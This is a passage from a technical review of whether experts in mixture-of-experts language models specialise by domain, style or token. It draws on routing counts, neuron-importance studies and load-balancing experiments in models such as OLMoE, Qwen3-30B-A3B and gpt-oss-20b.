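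*Geometric Regularization in MoEs* (Kim, 2026) found a similar mismatch in a small model with 8 experts per layer, trained on children's stories. Measured by squared cosine similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, the average overlap between two experts' weights was about 0.0005, while the overlap between their outputs on the same token was 0.57. Training the model to make the weights more distinct did not reduce the overlap in outputs. Across seven strengths of this training, the two kinds of overlap showed no significant correlation, although seven data points are enough to detect only a strong one.

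Expert weights are also a poor guide to routing. *Shape Mutating Expert Compression* (2026) found that in Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, pairs of experts that often run together have only slightly more similar weights than other pairs, with correlations no higher than 0.21 in the layers it reports.

### Four hard cases

The measures can disagree about the same expert. The table shows whether each would count it as specialised.

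| Expert | Domain share, enrichment, mutual information | Vocabulary share | Knockout cost by domain | Substitution test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the word "and" from every domain | No | Yes | No | Only if other experts handle "and" worse |
| Has an identical twin that receives another domain | Yes | Yes, for words peculiar to its domain | Yes | No |
| Serves several unrelated narrow topics | Only with narrow labels | Yes, for words peculiar to its topics | Only with narrow labels | Only if other experts handle those topics worse |
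| Is used everywhere, but its removal hurts only code | No | No | Yes, for code | Only if other experts handle code worse |

The "and" expert is clearly specialised, but in a word rather than a domain. *OpenMoE* (2024) calls this context-independent specialisation, because the token goes to the same few experts whatever text surrounds it. It can be mistaken for domain specialisation. If "and" were common in prose but rare in code, the expert would receive a larger share of prose tokens than of code tokens and appear to specialise in prose, though it responds only to the word.

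A substitution test is needed because two identical experts can look specialised on other tests. Suppose one receives all the medical text and the other all the legal text. Both would score high on every routing measure, and setting the first expert's output to zero would damage medical predictions because nothing replaces that output. Yet swapping the two experts would change nothing. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that experts which receive entirely different tokens may still learn similar functions.

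The measured enrichment of an expert with several topics depends on how finely the text is divided. For example, a corpus might have ten domains of equal size, and an expert might receive all the text on one narrow topic from each, where each topic makes up 1% of the corpus. The expert then receives 10% of every domain and 10% of the corpus, so its enrichment for each domain is 1. Measured by topic, its enrichment is 10 for each of the ten topics, though each makes up only a tenth of the text it receives.

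Lasy and colleagues argue that real experts often handle several unrelated topics, such as spices and instructions in the programming language C. They suggest that these topics can share an expert because they seldom occur together and so interfere little with each other. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) propose defining specialisation by how cleanly an expert represents the features of its input, which they studied in toy models. By that standard, an expert with several topics could count as specialised if it represented them separately, even though it would not be a specialist in one domain.

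A specialised expert is hardest to find when tokens are routed to it equally often in every kind of text, because its routing then looks like chance. Such an expert might do something that only code needs, such as tracking open brackets, and add almost nothing to other text.

### What the fragility argument requires

The first premise of the fragility argument is that each expert comes to serve one domain or style. This could be true of routing alone, but if the experts are interchangeable, misrouting does no harm. The argument therefore depends on functional specialisation, meaning that the model does worse on medical text when that text goes to experts other than its usual ones. The experts must also be narrow. If medical text is a tenth of the training data, an expert that receives it at twice that rate still gets four-fifths of its training from other text, so there is little reason to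 expect it to fail outside medicine.

Most published evidence about specialisation consists of routing counts, which take much less computation to collect than knockout results. One run over some text is enough to count the tokens routed to each expert. OLMoE has 1,024 experts across its 16 layers, so knocking out each one in turn takes 1,024 further runs, and substituting each expert for every other in its layer would take more than 64,000. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) rejects knockouts as too computationally demanding and too coarse, and instead measures the similarity between pairs of experts.

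Researchers still infer the experts' functions from these counts. *OLMoE* takes strong domain preferences in routing to suggest that the experts share little knowledge. *Elastic MoE* (2025) interprets a rise in mutual information from 0.047 to 0.063 as a sign that experts have distinct functions. Either conclusion may be right, but the counts would be the same if the experts were interchangeable.

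Some direct evidence indicates that routing statistics are a poor guide to function. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) ranked the active experts for 200 tokens in each of five layers of three models. They used four rankings, including one based on how often the router selects an expert overall, and compared the effects of removing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked active experts for each token. None of the rankings reliably predicted which removal would do more harm. They did not test rankings by domain, which might do better.

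Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) came closer to a substitution test in *UniPool*. In three models, they replaced the router of one layer in the deeper half with random selection, and average accuracy on five tasks fell by only 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points. Experts in those layers therefore seem largely interchangeable, at least for these tasks. But they changed only one layer at a time, so the other layers could compensate, whereas unfamiliar text might disturb the routing in many layers at once.

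## Whether experts divide text by domain, style or token

Researchers who have examined trained models disagree about whether each expert comes to serve one domain or style, partly because they studied different models and recorded the routing at different points in the text. Their combined results suggest that experts receive some kinds of text more often than others. But a typical expert handles several unrelated kinds of input, and the text of a typical domain goes to many experts.

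### Early findings

Three MoE papers from 2024 reported different routing patterns. *Mixtral of Experts* describes Mistral's model, which has 8 experts per layer and activates 2 of them. The paper compared routing across sections of the Pile, a corpus that includes scientific papers, computer code and medical research. As Lasy and colleagues recount, it found no "obvious patterns in the assignment of experts based on the topic" and concluded that routing followed syntax more closely. *OpenMoE* found that each token mostly went to the same few experts regardless of the surrounding text. *OLMoE* found that text from different domains went to markedly different experts.

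Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences between the models. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that OpenMoE had too little training, and that Mixtral's experts stayed similar because its developers started from a dense model. The next section discusses such causes.

Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer and 4 active. They ran about 10 million tokens from 16 sections of the Pile through the model and computed each expert's enrichment for each section, where 1 means no preference. Most values were close to 1 in early, middle and late layers. If each section had its own experts, most would be near 0 and a few would be very high. A few experts, however, received far more than their share of GitHub or ArXiv text.

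This is good evidence that experts don't divide text by the Pile's sections. But the sections are grouped by source rather than subject, and an expert for programming might receive text from web forums as well as from GitHub. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that experts could divide text in ways that don't match the sections, though they still expect some correlation between the sections and most plausible sets of domains.

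### How much the token itself determines

OpenMoE's claim that routing depends on the token alone is partly right. Lasy and colleagues tested how well different kinds of information predict the router's choices. Their simplest predictor looked up which experts a token had most often gone to in other text. Another also used the previous token. A third used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a model's internal state into many components, each tending to respond to one recognisable pattern. The table gives each predictor's F1 score, which combines the share of its predictions that were right with the share of the router's actual choices that it predicted.

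| Information used | OLMoE, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Current and previous token | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Features of the internal state | 0.74 | 0.73 |

OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b both activate one expert in eight, so a predictor that selected every expert for every token would score about 0.22. Predicting from the token alone scores much higher than this in OLMoE, but only slightly higher in the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, where the router must be responding mainly to context. Token-based prediction worked better in the early layers of gpt-oss-20b, scoring 0.47 in layer 4.

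Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick observed the same change with depth more directly. They gave gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in computer code. In the first layer, the two uses of the word went to mostly the same experts, but in later layers they had fewer experts in common. A six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts gave a similar result. Each result comes from a single example, but both fit the way attention adds context to a token's vector at each layer.

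Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) used many more cases in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*. They had MoE models solve each problem in a set 64 times, then compared the routing where the models produced the same token. When Qwen models produced the marker that ends a reply, fewer than 5% of a solution's closest matches in routing came from a different problem. When gpt-oss produced the marker that opens the final answer, fewer than 1% of the closest matches came from a different reasoning-effort setting (low, medium or high).

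Routing therefore carries information about the problem and about how the model is working on it. However, Chen, Yu and colleagues held fixed the token that the model was about to produce. The experts were processing the token before it, which could differ between problems. OpenMoE's claim concerns the token an expert receives, so the experiment is a weaker test of that claim than it first appears.

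### Experts used in every domain

A different objection to domain specialisation is that a few experts receive most of the routing weight whatever the subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MMLU, grouping its 57 subjects into nine domains. They averaged the router's weights for each domain and ranked the experts in every layer. They counted an expert as part of a layer's "standing committee" if it ranked near the top in more than 80% of the domains and no other candidate had both a higher and a steadier rank.

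The committees had two to five members in the highlighted layers. In one deep layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 4 of the 64 routed experts received 70.5% of the routing weight. In a middle layer of OLMoE, 2 of 64 received 29.7%. The leading experts were largely the same from one domain to another. Their average Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.87 in all three models. For comparison, two sets of eight experts with seven in common would score 7/9, or 0.78.

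These figures probably overstate how much the domains share. By default, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice questions tend to end the same way whatever their subject, so routing there may reflect the format more than the domain. Load balancing makes it unlikely that two or three experts would take so much of the weight over a whole corpus, which also suggests that routing at the last token is unusual. The study includes supplementary tests on ordinary web text, but its main results come from MMLU.

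The committees' membership was not very stable either. When Wang, Xu and colleagues reduced the number of active experts in OLMoE from eight to six, only 39% of the original members remained, and with four active experts, 17% did.

They also tested whether the committees mattered by suppressing their members in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. Accuracy fell from 39% to 12% in an early layer, 9% in a middle one and 3% in a late one, while the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to more than a third. They acknowledge that they did not compare this with removing other experts that are used as often. The 3% score for the late layer is also odd, because a model that had only lost its knowledge could still guess, and would get about a quarter of four-option questions right. This suggests that the suppression damaged the model's ability to give an answer at all, which would fit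 with a committee that handles the question format.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that gpt-oss-20b used nearly identical experts in its late layers while reading a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The patterns diverged once the model began to answer the question. In another test, they kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing the ones that a single handwritten paragraph used most. The loss on prompts from four topics rose by less than 10%, but it rose substantially when they included the model's replies.

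They attribute this to the late layers preparing the opening tokens of the reply, which in this model are the same for every question. Removing the chat formatting reduced the effect, and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, a model without a reasoning mode, showed no comparable effect. Studies that record routing only while a model processes a prompt can therefore miss differences between domains that appear when it generates text.

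Some experts seem to take part in almost everything. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that common words such as "the" and "in", and question words such as "which", repeatedly went to committee members across domains, while specialised terms were spread over many experts. But in the layers they highlight, experts outside the committees still receive between 30% and 70% of the routing weight, and these experts could specialise.

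### Fine-grained roles

Herbst and colleagues argue that both sides of the older debate had the wrong categories. In their view, experts are neither broad domain specialists nor processors of particular tokens, but perform narrow linguistic or semantic tasks. The expert for closing LaTeX brackets described earlier is one example. Others include

- an expert in layer 1 of OLMoE that completes chemical and biological word endings, such as those after "-amine";
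- an expert in ERNIE that responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "or", and promotes likely continuations;
- an expert in layer 4 of OLMoE that works mostly on patents and legal documents;
- an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B that responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran;
- an expert in layer 14 of OLMoE that completes the rules of role-playing games.

The patent expert is almost a domain specialist, and Herbst and colleagues say that such experts are mostly in middle and late layers. The other experts have much narrower roles than those described in the first premise.

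Herbst and colleagues generated these descriptions automatically for hundreds of experts. For each expert, they collected 20 passages in which its output, scaled by its routing weight, was largest, and asked a language model to describe the expert's role in one sentence. A second language model used this description to sort 20 new passages, 10 in which the expert was active and 10 in which other experts were. Most descriptions achieved an F1 score above 0.8.

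That result is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering "active" would score 0.67 on an evenly divided set. Lasy and colleagues tested descriptions written the same way on a harder set, in which only 15% of the passages were positive and always answering "active" would score 0.26. The descriptions scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, they were so narrow that they scored zero.

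Herbst and colleagues measured when an expert changes the model's internal state most, while Lasy and colleagues measured when the router selects it. Still, the results of the harder test suggest that a one-sentence description covers the cases where an expert has the strongest effect and leaves out much of what it does the rest of the time.

Herbst and colleagues also checked whether the described experts affected the model's predictions. For each of 30 experts in OLMoE, they wrote sentences in which that expert should promote a particular word. One expert, for example, should activate at the second "the" in "We need to address the elephant in the room" and promote "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the intended word. On sentences written for other experts, the router selected it 20% of the time.

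But OLMoE activates only 8 of its 64 experts, so a randomly chosen expert would go unselected 87.5% of the time. A selected expert would also be likely to rank among the top eight contributors, since unselected experts contribute nothing. The experiment therefore shows that the descriptions help predict when an expert runs, but it is weaker evidence about what the expert does.

Herbst and colleagues' specialisation scores, described earlier, give further support. In late layers of OLMoE, the words that experts promote differed from the layer's average much more when sorted into 5,000 clusters than into 10. Some increase was inevitable, because finer categories generally reveal more difference between any two distributions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that these experts specialise in small groups of words rather than in broad topics.

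### Several unrelated topics in one expert

Lasy and colleagues hypothesise that each expert handles a collection of narrow, largely unrelated topics. They contrast this superposed specialisation hypothesis with the domain specialisation hypothesis, in which each expert handles one coherent domain.

Both hypotheses start from the fact that text contains many more narrow topics than a layer has experts. Medicine alone includes anatomy, diseases and surgical procedures. Each expert must therefore handle several topics, and the hypotheses differ on whether those topics are related. One argument for grouping unrelated topics is that they interfere less with each other. Lasy and colleagues also suggest that load balancing can send related text to different experts. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, spreading its tokens evenly means sending each subject to many experts.

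To test the hypotheses, they found for each expert the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it. A language model described each feature, and a clustering program sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. They then counted how many groups each expert's 20 features fell into.

If every expert served one domain, the count would be 1. If the features were a random assortment, the expected count would be

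$$50\left[1-\left(\frac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right] \approx 16.6,$$

because each group has a chance of $(49/50)^{20}$, or about 67%, of receiving none of the 20. The average was 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. Experts' topics are thus more closely related than a random assortment, but far from uniform. One expert responded to medical conditions and electronic components.

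A count of exactly 1 is a strict test of the domain hypothesis, since a broad domain such as medicine could reasonably cover several of the 50 groups. The method may also exaggerate the variety, because Lasy and colleagues assigned each feature to at most one expert. If ten experts all respond to medical text, this divides the medical features among them and may fill the rest of each expert's list with other features. Still, neither point seems enough to count 11 groups as a single domain.

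Topics that seem unrelated may still need the same processing from the model. For example, an expert that closes brackets in code, mathematics and bibliographies does one job, but its features might fall into three groups. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether tokens share an expert because they have similar content or because they need similar processing. Their results are therefore compatible with some of the task specialists that Herbst and colleagues describe, but hard to reconcile with the view that one short description can cover everything an expert does.

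### Different neurons for different domains

Zhou and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings. They argue that domain specialisation exists, but that researchers have looked for it in whole experts rather than in neurons. In their account, each domain relies on its own set of neurons inside experts that also serve other domains.

They studied six models, including OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on nine sets of text. Four sets consisted of multiple-choice questions about everyday conversation, mathematics, medicine and Chinese-language subjects. The other five consisted of free text in the same four categories and in code. For each set $D$, they scored the importance of every neuron $i$ as

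$$I_i(D) = \lVert w_i \rVert \sqrt{\sum_{t \in D} \left[\,p(t)\,a_i(t)\,\right]^2}.$$

Here $a_i(t)$ is how strongly the neuron responds to token $t$, $p(t)$ is the weight the router gives the neuron's expert (zero if the router does not select that expert), and $w_i$ is the vector through which the neuron affects the expert's output. A neuron scores highly if it often makes large contributions.

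Zhou and colleagues then took the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two text samples from the same set shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, depending on the model. Samples from different sets shared 15% to 24%, and random selection would give about 6%.

Different routing alone could produce such a gap, since an expert's neurons contribute only when the router selects that expert. To check this, Zhou and colleagues calculated how much the top neurons would overlap if the neurons within each expert kept the same order of importance for all text. For example, if one expert supplied 100 of the top neurons for medicine and 60 for mathematics, all 60 would be among the 100. On this assumption, different sets would share 29% of their neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 40% in OLMoE. The actual figures were 16% and 24%, so different kinds of text use partly different neurons even within the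 same expert.

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the gap merely reflected differences in vocabulary. Between 6 and 11 tokens, depending on the model, occurred in every sample of text. When they scored the neurons on these tokens alone, the overlap between different sets rose, for example from 24% to 48% in OLMoE. But the overlap within a set rose too, and the gap remained at 74% to 91% of its original size. So a model uses different neurons for the same token in different domains. This test controls for token identity better than the study by Chen, Yu and colleagues, because it fixes the token that the experts process.

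Zhou and colleagues found that between 66% and 83% of the neurons important for only one set of text lay in 13% to 23% of a layer's experts. The router also tended to favour an expert for the kind of text in which its neurons specialised. The median correlation between routing preference and neuron specialisation was between 0.37 and 0.67. This would explain why some researchers see domain preferences in routing while others, looking at what individual experts receive, see a mixture.

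In Qwen3-30B-A3B, setting the 10% of neurons most important for multiple-choice conversation questions to zero reduced accuracy on WinoGrande, a two-option commonsense reasoning test, from 70% to 49%, about chance level. Doing the same to an equal number of less important neurons resulted in 72% accuracy.

The pruning experiments are more informative about differences between kinds of text. When Zhou and colleagues removed half the neurons from Qwen3-30B-A3B, keeping those that mattered most across 11 sets of text, the model solved only 4% of the problems in MBPP, a programming test. When they used only the five free-text sets to choose which neurons to keep, it solved 67%. Programming ability therefore depends on many neurons that are not the ones that matter most for a broader mixture of text.

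The score measures how large a neuron's contributions are, not whether they improve the prediction or whether other neurons could replace them. The sets of text also differ in several ways at once, including subject, language, source and format, so the 15% to 24% does not measure the difference between domains alone.

Herbst and colleagues had already found that individual neurons are easier to interpret in MoE experts than in dense models. For each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code, they trained a simple classifier to recognise the concept from a single neuron. OLMoE, with about 1 billion active parameters, did better than a 7-billion-parameter dense model from the same family. They used the best neuron for each concept from any expert in any layer, which gave the MoE models many more chances to succeed. The result still fits the idea that specialisation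 is easier to find in neurons than in whole experts.

### Style, format and language

The first premise would still hold if experts specialised in style instead of domain. Zhou and colleagues provide the most direct evidence because they compared free text and multiple-choice questions in the same category. The table shows the overlap between sets of important neurons for six models, averaged over four selection thresholds from the top 1% to the top 12.5%.

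| What differs between the two samples | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Only the individual texts | 61% (free text), 67% (multiple choice) |
| Format, within one category | 35% |
| Category, within one format | 15% (free text), 21% (multiple choice) |

Changing the format of the text replaces many of the important neurons, but changing its category replaces more. In five of the six models, the two most similar sets were the medical free text and the medical multiple-choice questions, which shared 41% to 52% of their important neurons at the 6.25% threshold.

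The 35% probably overstates the effect of format alone. The two medical sets came from different collections, one that included conversations with doctors and one that included exam questions. The multiple-choice mathematics set also contained science questions. A cleaner test would put the same questions in both formats.

The experiment by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick on mathematical solutions is also relevant to style. They took solutions to 30 competition problems from 60 different models and had three MoE models process them. For each solution, they identified the smallest group of experts that handled 80% of the processing. The Jaccard similarity between two solutions' groups was about 60% when different models had solved the same problem, about the same when one model had solved two different problems, and clearly higher when one model had solved the same problem twice.

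Which model wrote a solution therefore affected the routing about as much as which problem it solved. This effect can't be attributed to style alone, because two models may also use different methods or write at different lengths. All the texts were competition mathematics, so the experiment does not compare domains. The experts used also overlapped considerably, since two groups of equal size with a similarity of 60% share three-quarters of their members.

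In a smaller experiment, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave Ling-mini, an MoE model, pairs of prompts that differed in only one respect. One pair asked for explanations of the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, another asked for different concepts in the same style, and a third asked for solutions to competition problems in different languages. In every pair, the model used nearly the same experts to read both prompts. Once it began to write, the routing stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and nothing in the prompts indicated which would happen.

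Language can strongly affect specialization. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the two Chinese sets shared 61% of their important neurons in OLMoE, more than any other pair, despite their different formats. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) distinguishes language-exclusive experts, whose routing one language dominates, from language-shared experts, which are among the most used for a language although no language dominates their routing. The number of experts counted as exclusive depends on the chosen threshold.

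Experts can also divide up grammar. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) found that a bilingual model used experts 1 and 3 more for grammatical test sentences and experts 3 to 5 more for syntactic ones, though no expert was exclusive to either category.

### Which form of the premise survives

In the models that researchers have examined, most experts have a mixture of roles, many of them narrower than a domain, such as completing a word ending or closing a bracket. A few experts come close to serving a single domain or style, such as one that handles patents and legal text.

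Even the experts with the strongest preferences spend most of their time on other text. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts that Zhou and colleagues found to be enriched for one of their nine sets handled an average of 40% of the routing for that set and 14% of the routing for each of the others. If all nine sets contained the same number of tokens, the preferred set would make up only

$$\frac{0.40}{0.40 + 8 \times 0.14} \approx 26\%$$

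of what these experts processed. For OLMoE the figure would be about 19%, compared with 11% if they had no preference. These experts are therefore not narrow in the sense that the fragility argument requires.

Experts do specialize by domain to some degree. Each domain relies on partly distinct neurons, which are disproportionately located in a minority of experts, and the router selects those experts more often for that domain. The format of the text has a similar effect. Misrouting could therefore still cause harm. If a reworded medical question went to different experts, many of the neurons that normally process medical text would not run, even if the replacement experts had been trained on a broad range of text.

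If a shift in the input sent tokens to different experts, the harm would depend on whether those experts contain neurons that can perform the same function. Neither routing counts nor measures of neuron importance can show this. Because format affects which experts are used, rewording a question could change some of the neurons that process it even if its subject stays the same. This risk would be smaller if experts divided text purely by domain.

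## How training choices make experts more or less specialised

Specialisation develops during training, so two models with the same arrangement of experts can divide text differently. Load balancing has the best-documented effect. The experts' size and initial weights may also matter, and some developers decide in advance which domain each expert will learn.

### Balancing over small and large batches

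The load penalty in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) grew as the experts' loads within a batch of inputs became less even. Modern training divides each batch among many processors, and most open-source training software calculates the penalty separately on each one. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) pointed out that one processor may hold only a few sequences, often from a single domain. If those sequences are all code, balancing the load means spreading code across every expert.

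Suppose a layer has four experts, one active per token, and the router sends code to experts 1 and 2 and fiction to experts 3 and 4. On a processor that holds only code, the penalty defined earlier (without its coefficient) is 4 × (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = 2, twice its value for an even load. Over a batch that is half code and half fiction, each expert receives a quarter of the tokens and the penalty is 1. The penalty therefore discourages the router from separating code and fiction when it is computed on that processor alone, but not when it is computed over the mixed batch.

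Qiu and colleagues made the second calculation practical by having processors share their token counts, which takes only one number per expert. They then compared models trained with balancing over different numbers of sequences.

| Total and active parameters, training tokens | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 and 0.6 billion, 120 billion tokens | 4 | 8.167 | 41.6 | 13.6 |
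| | 512 | 8.038 | 43.5 | 15.3 |
| 15 and 2.5 billion, 400 billion tokens | 16 | 5.778 | 60.0 | 48.1 |
| | 512 | 5.603 | 60.8 | 54.3 |
| 43 and 6.6 billion, 120 billion tokens | 8 | 5.862 | 55.0 | 42.1 |
| | 128, with counts accumulated over several steps | 5.779 | 57.3 | 46.3 |

Routing also changed. With small-batch balancing, no expert received more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics. With large-batch balancing, many experts each received over 20% of the mathematical tokens, compared with at most 6% by chance. Several kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, which hardly overlapped with those most used for code.

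A larger batch gives a steadier estimate of each expert's load and a more varied mixture of text. To separate these effects, Qiu and colleagues calculated the load from a random sample of the large batch, using only as many tokens as a small batch contains. Perplexity in the smallest model was 8.041, almost as good as with the full large batch, so variety accounts for nearly all of the gain. Reducing the small-batch penalty to an eighth of its strength barely helped, giving a perplexity of 8.159.

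Switching from small-batch to large-batch balancing lowered perplexity more when it happened earlier. In a longer run of the smallest model, perplexity was 7.383 with small-batch balancing throughout, 7.322 with a switch halfway through training, 7.283 with a switch after a tenth of training, and 7.199 with large-batch balancing throughout. This fits the earlier finding that routing settles early.

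Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured specialisation mainly by how often the router selects each expert. Their results therefore show that routing specialisation changed. The better scores suggest, but do not prove, that the experts' functions also diverged.

### Why balancing can hide a topic from the router

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a mathematical explanation, which they call Proposition 2. They write the vector of each token $t$ in a batch as

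$$x_t = \mu + \xi_t,$$

where $\mu$ is what all the tokens have in common and $\xi_t$ is what distinguishes each one. The $\xi_t$ average to zero. In place of the usual penalty they use a simpler one, the squared distance between the experts' average shares and an even share of $1/N$ each.

If the router's scores are small, the softmax is almost linear. With $\bar{w}$ as the average of the experts' router vectors, the share of expert $i$ is then

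$$p_i(x_t) \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N}(w_i - \bar{w}) \cdot (\mu + \xi_t).$$

Averaging over the batch removes $\xi_t$:

$$\bar{p}_i \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N}(w_i - \bar{w}) \cdot \mu.$$

The penalty is near zero only if $w_i \cdot \mu$ is nearly the same for every expert. The common component then adds the same amount to every score, so it cannot affect which experts the router selects.

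In a batch of medical articles, $\mu$ includes the features that mark the text as medical, so balancing trains the router to ignore them. In a mixed batch, those features belong to $\xi_t$ instead, which drops out of the average. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick add that the common component of small batches keeps changing, which may prevent the router from finding informative differences at all.

The proposition describes a router that learns only to balance its load, but a real router also learns to predict text. The paper therefore predicts that a real router will reduce the influence of the common component without eliminating it. It reports this pattern in gpt-oss-20b, where tokens' vectors become more alike in later layers but the router gives their common component little weight. Trinity-Mini-Base, whose developers balanced its load without a penalty, did not suppress the common component.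 However, its developers also used a different optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters), and its vectors did not become more alike with depth, so there was less to suppress. A fair test of the penalty's effect would need two models that differ only in the penalty.

### Very strong balancing

In *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*, Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues (2026) studied models whose routers give experts almost equal shares for each token. They measured this evenness by entropy, which is zero when one expert gets everything and highest when all shares are equal. Average entropy was 91% of the maximum in gpt-oss-20b and 74% in Mixtral. They call routing above roughly 85% over-dispersed and attribute it to aggressive balancing. They report a penalty coefficient of 0.9 for gpt-oss-20b and about 0.001 for Mixtral.

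Over-dispersed experts are not interchangeable. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues removed a quarter of the experts from gpt-oss-20b, choosing them in several ways, and tested the pruned models on competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

| How they chose the experts to keep | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| All experts kept | 77% | 64% |
| Largest routing share | 47% | 57% |
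| Largest routing share combined with size of output | 73% | 48% |
| Protecting the domain that would lose most | 63% | 65% |
| At random | 33% | 50% |

Mathematics and science evidently depend on partly different experts. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues argue that an expert with an average overall load can still matter a great deal to one domain, because small differences between domains don't show up in a global average.

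It is less clear that strong balancing creates this problem. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B has an entropy of only about 69%, yet removing experts based on their routing share and output size reduced its AIME score from 76% to 36%. Protecting the worst-affected domain kept the score at 72%. The models also differ in many ways besides the penalty coefficient.

Experts can specialise by domain even when the router's entropy is high. OLMoE's entropy is 92.5% of the maximum, yet its routing varies more by domain than Mixtral's, whose router spreads probability less evenly. The router selects the highest-scoring experts however small their lead, so it can choose the same experts consistently even when the probabilities are nearly equal.

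### Balancing without a penalty

Replacing the penalty with an adjustable bias removes a training signal that competes with text prediction. The bias still depends on token counts, so performance can vary with how much text those counts cover. In Qiu and colleagues' smallest model, perplexity fell from 8.521 to 8.080 when the counts used to adjust the bias covered 512 sequences instead of 4. With the penalty, the same change lowered perplexity from 8.167 to 8.038.

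Over large batches, the router's scores were also somewhat less concentrated with the bias method than with the penalty. This is no evidence that removing the penalty makes experts more specialised, although the two methods also used different functions to turn scores into weights. *Slicing and Dicing* found that most strengths of penalty and bias gave a similar prediction loss, but that adjusting the bias in large steps did some harm in layers with 512 or more experts.

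### Small experts and shared experts

Designers use small experts and shared experts partly to encourage specialisation, but most of the evidence on them concerns prediction loss. *Slicing and Dicing* found that experts worked best at between a quarter and a half of the width of a dense layer in models with 50 million active parameters, and at an eighth or less in models with 300 million. Giving part of the active capacity to a shared expert left the loss about the same or raised it in every configuration.

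In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) provide more direct evidence about specialisation. Their comparison model had 127 small routed experts and one shared expert, and balanced its load over large batches. They grouped tokens from 12,000 documents by the scores the router gave each expert. The groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, and each document's tokens were scattered over many groups.

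One would expect a shared expert to absorb function words such as "the" and "of", so the shared expert did not have the intended effect on routing here. The result also suggests that large-batch balancing allows topics to separate but doesn't ensure it. It doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues' results, because a model can sort tokens mainly by grammar and still use some experts more for mathematics.

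### Starting from copies of a dense model

Upcycling builds an MoE model from a trained dense one, with each expert starting as a copy of the dense feed-forward layer. At first all the experts compute the same thing, so it makes no difference which ones the router picks. They diverge only as they train on different tokens. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggested in passing that this explains Mixtral's routing, but they did not test it.

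Copies of a model can specialise if they train on different data. In *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024), each copy of a seed model trains separately on its own dataset, and the copies then become experts in one MoE model. In *Flexible and Effective Mixing of Large Language Models* (2024), Lee, Wynter and Ganti skipped this training by combining existing models of the same architecture that had already been fine-tuned, including one for mathematics.

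One combined model had four experts and an untrained router with random weights, which selected two experts for each token. It did only slightly worse than a version that ran all four experts and weighted them equally. The experts therefore seem to have remained similar enough to replace one another on many tasks. Training the router helped mainly in mathematics, where one expert had specialised training.

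### Experts assigned to domains

It is uncertain how specialised the experts are in the models discussed so far. Some developers remove this uncertainty by deciding which domain each expert learns. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced every feed-forward layer with eight experts and trained each expert on documents from a different source, such as court opinions, medical papers, Reddit or product reviews.

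These experts specialised in what they learned as well as in which text they received. When Gururangan and colleagues removed the expert for the domain being tested, the smallest model's average perplexity on the training domains rose from 18.2 to 28.5, close to the 30.6 of models that had never trained on that domain. The remaining experts could make up for only a small part of what the missing one had learned.

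Text from a new domain has no expert of its own, so the model weights the existing experts by how well each predicts the text so far:

$$P(D = j \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{P(x_{<t} \mid D = j)\, P(D = j)}{\sum_{k} P(x_{<t} \mid D = k)\, P(D = k)}.$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, $P(x_{<t} \mid D = j)$ is the probability that the model assigns to that text when using expert $j$, and $P(D = j)$ is expert $j$'s starting weight. If the medical and news experts start with equal weights, the medical expert assigns the text three times the probability that the news expert does, and the other experts' weights are negligible, then the medical expert receives a weight of 75% and the news expert 25%. For research papers on COVID-19, the model divided most of the weight between its medical expert and two news experts.

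Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, went further by making each expert a complete language model. They spent half of the training on a shared seed model, then trained each copy of it on one domain. On new text, they combined the copies' predictions using the same kind of weights.

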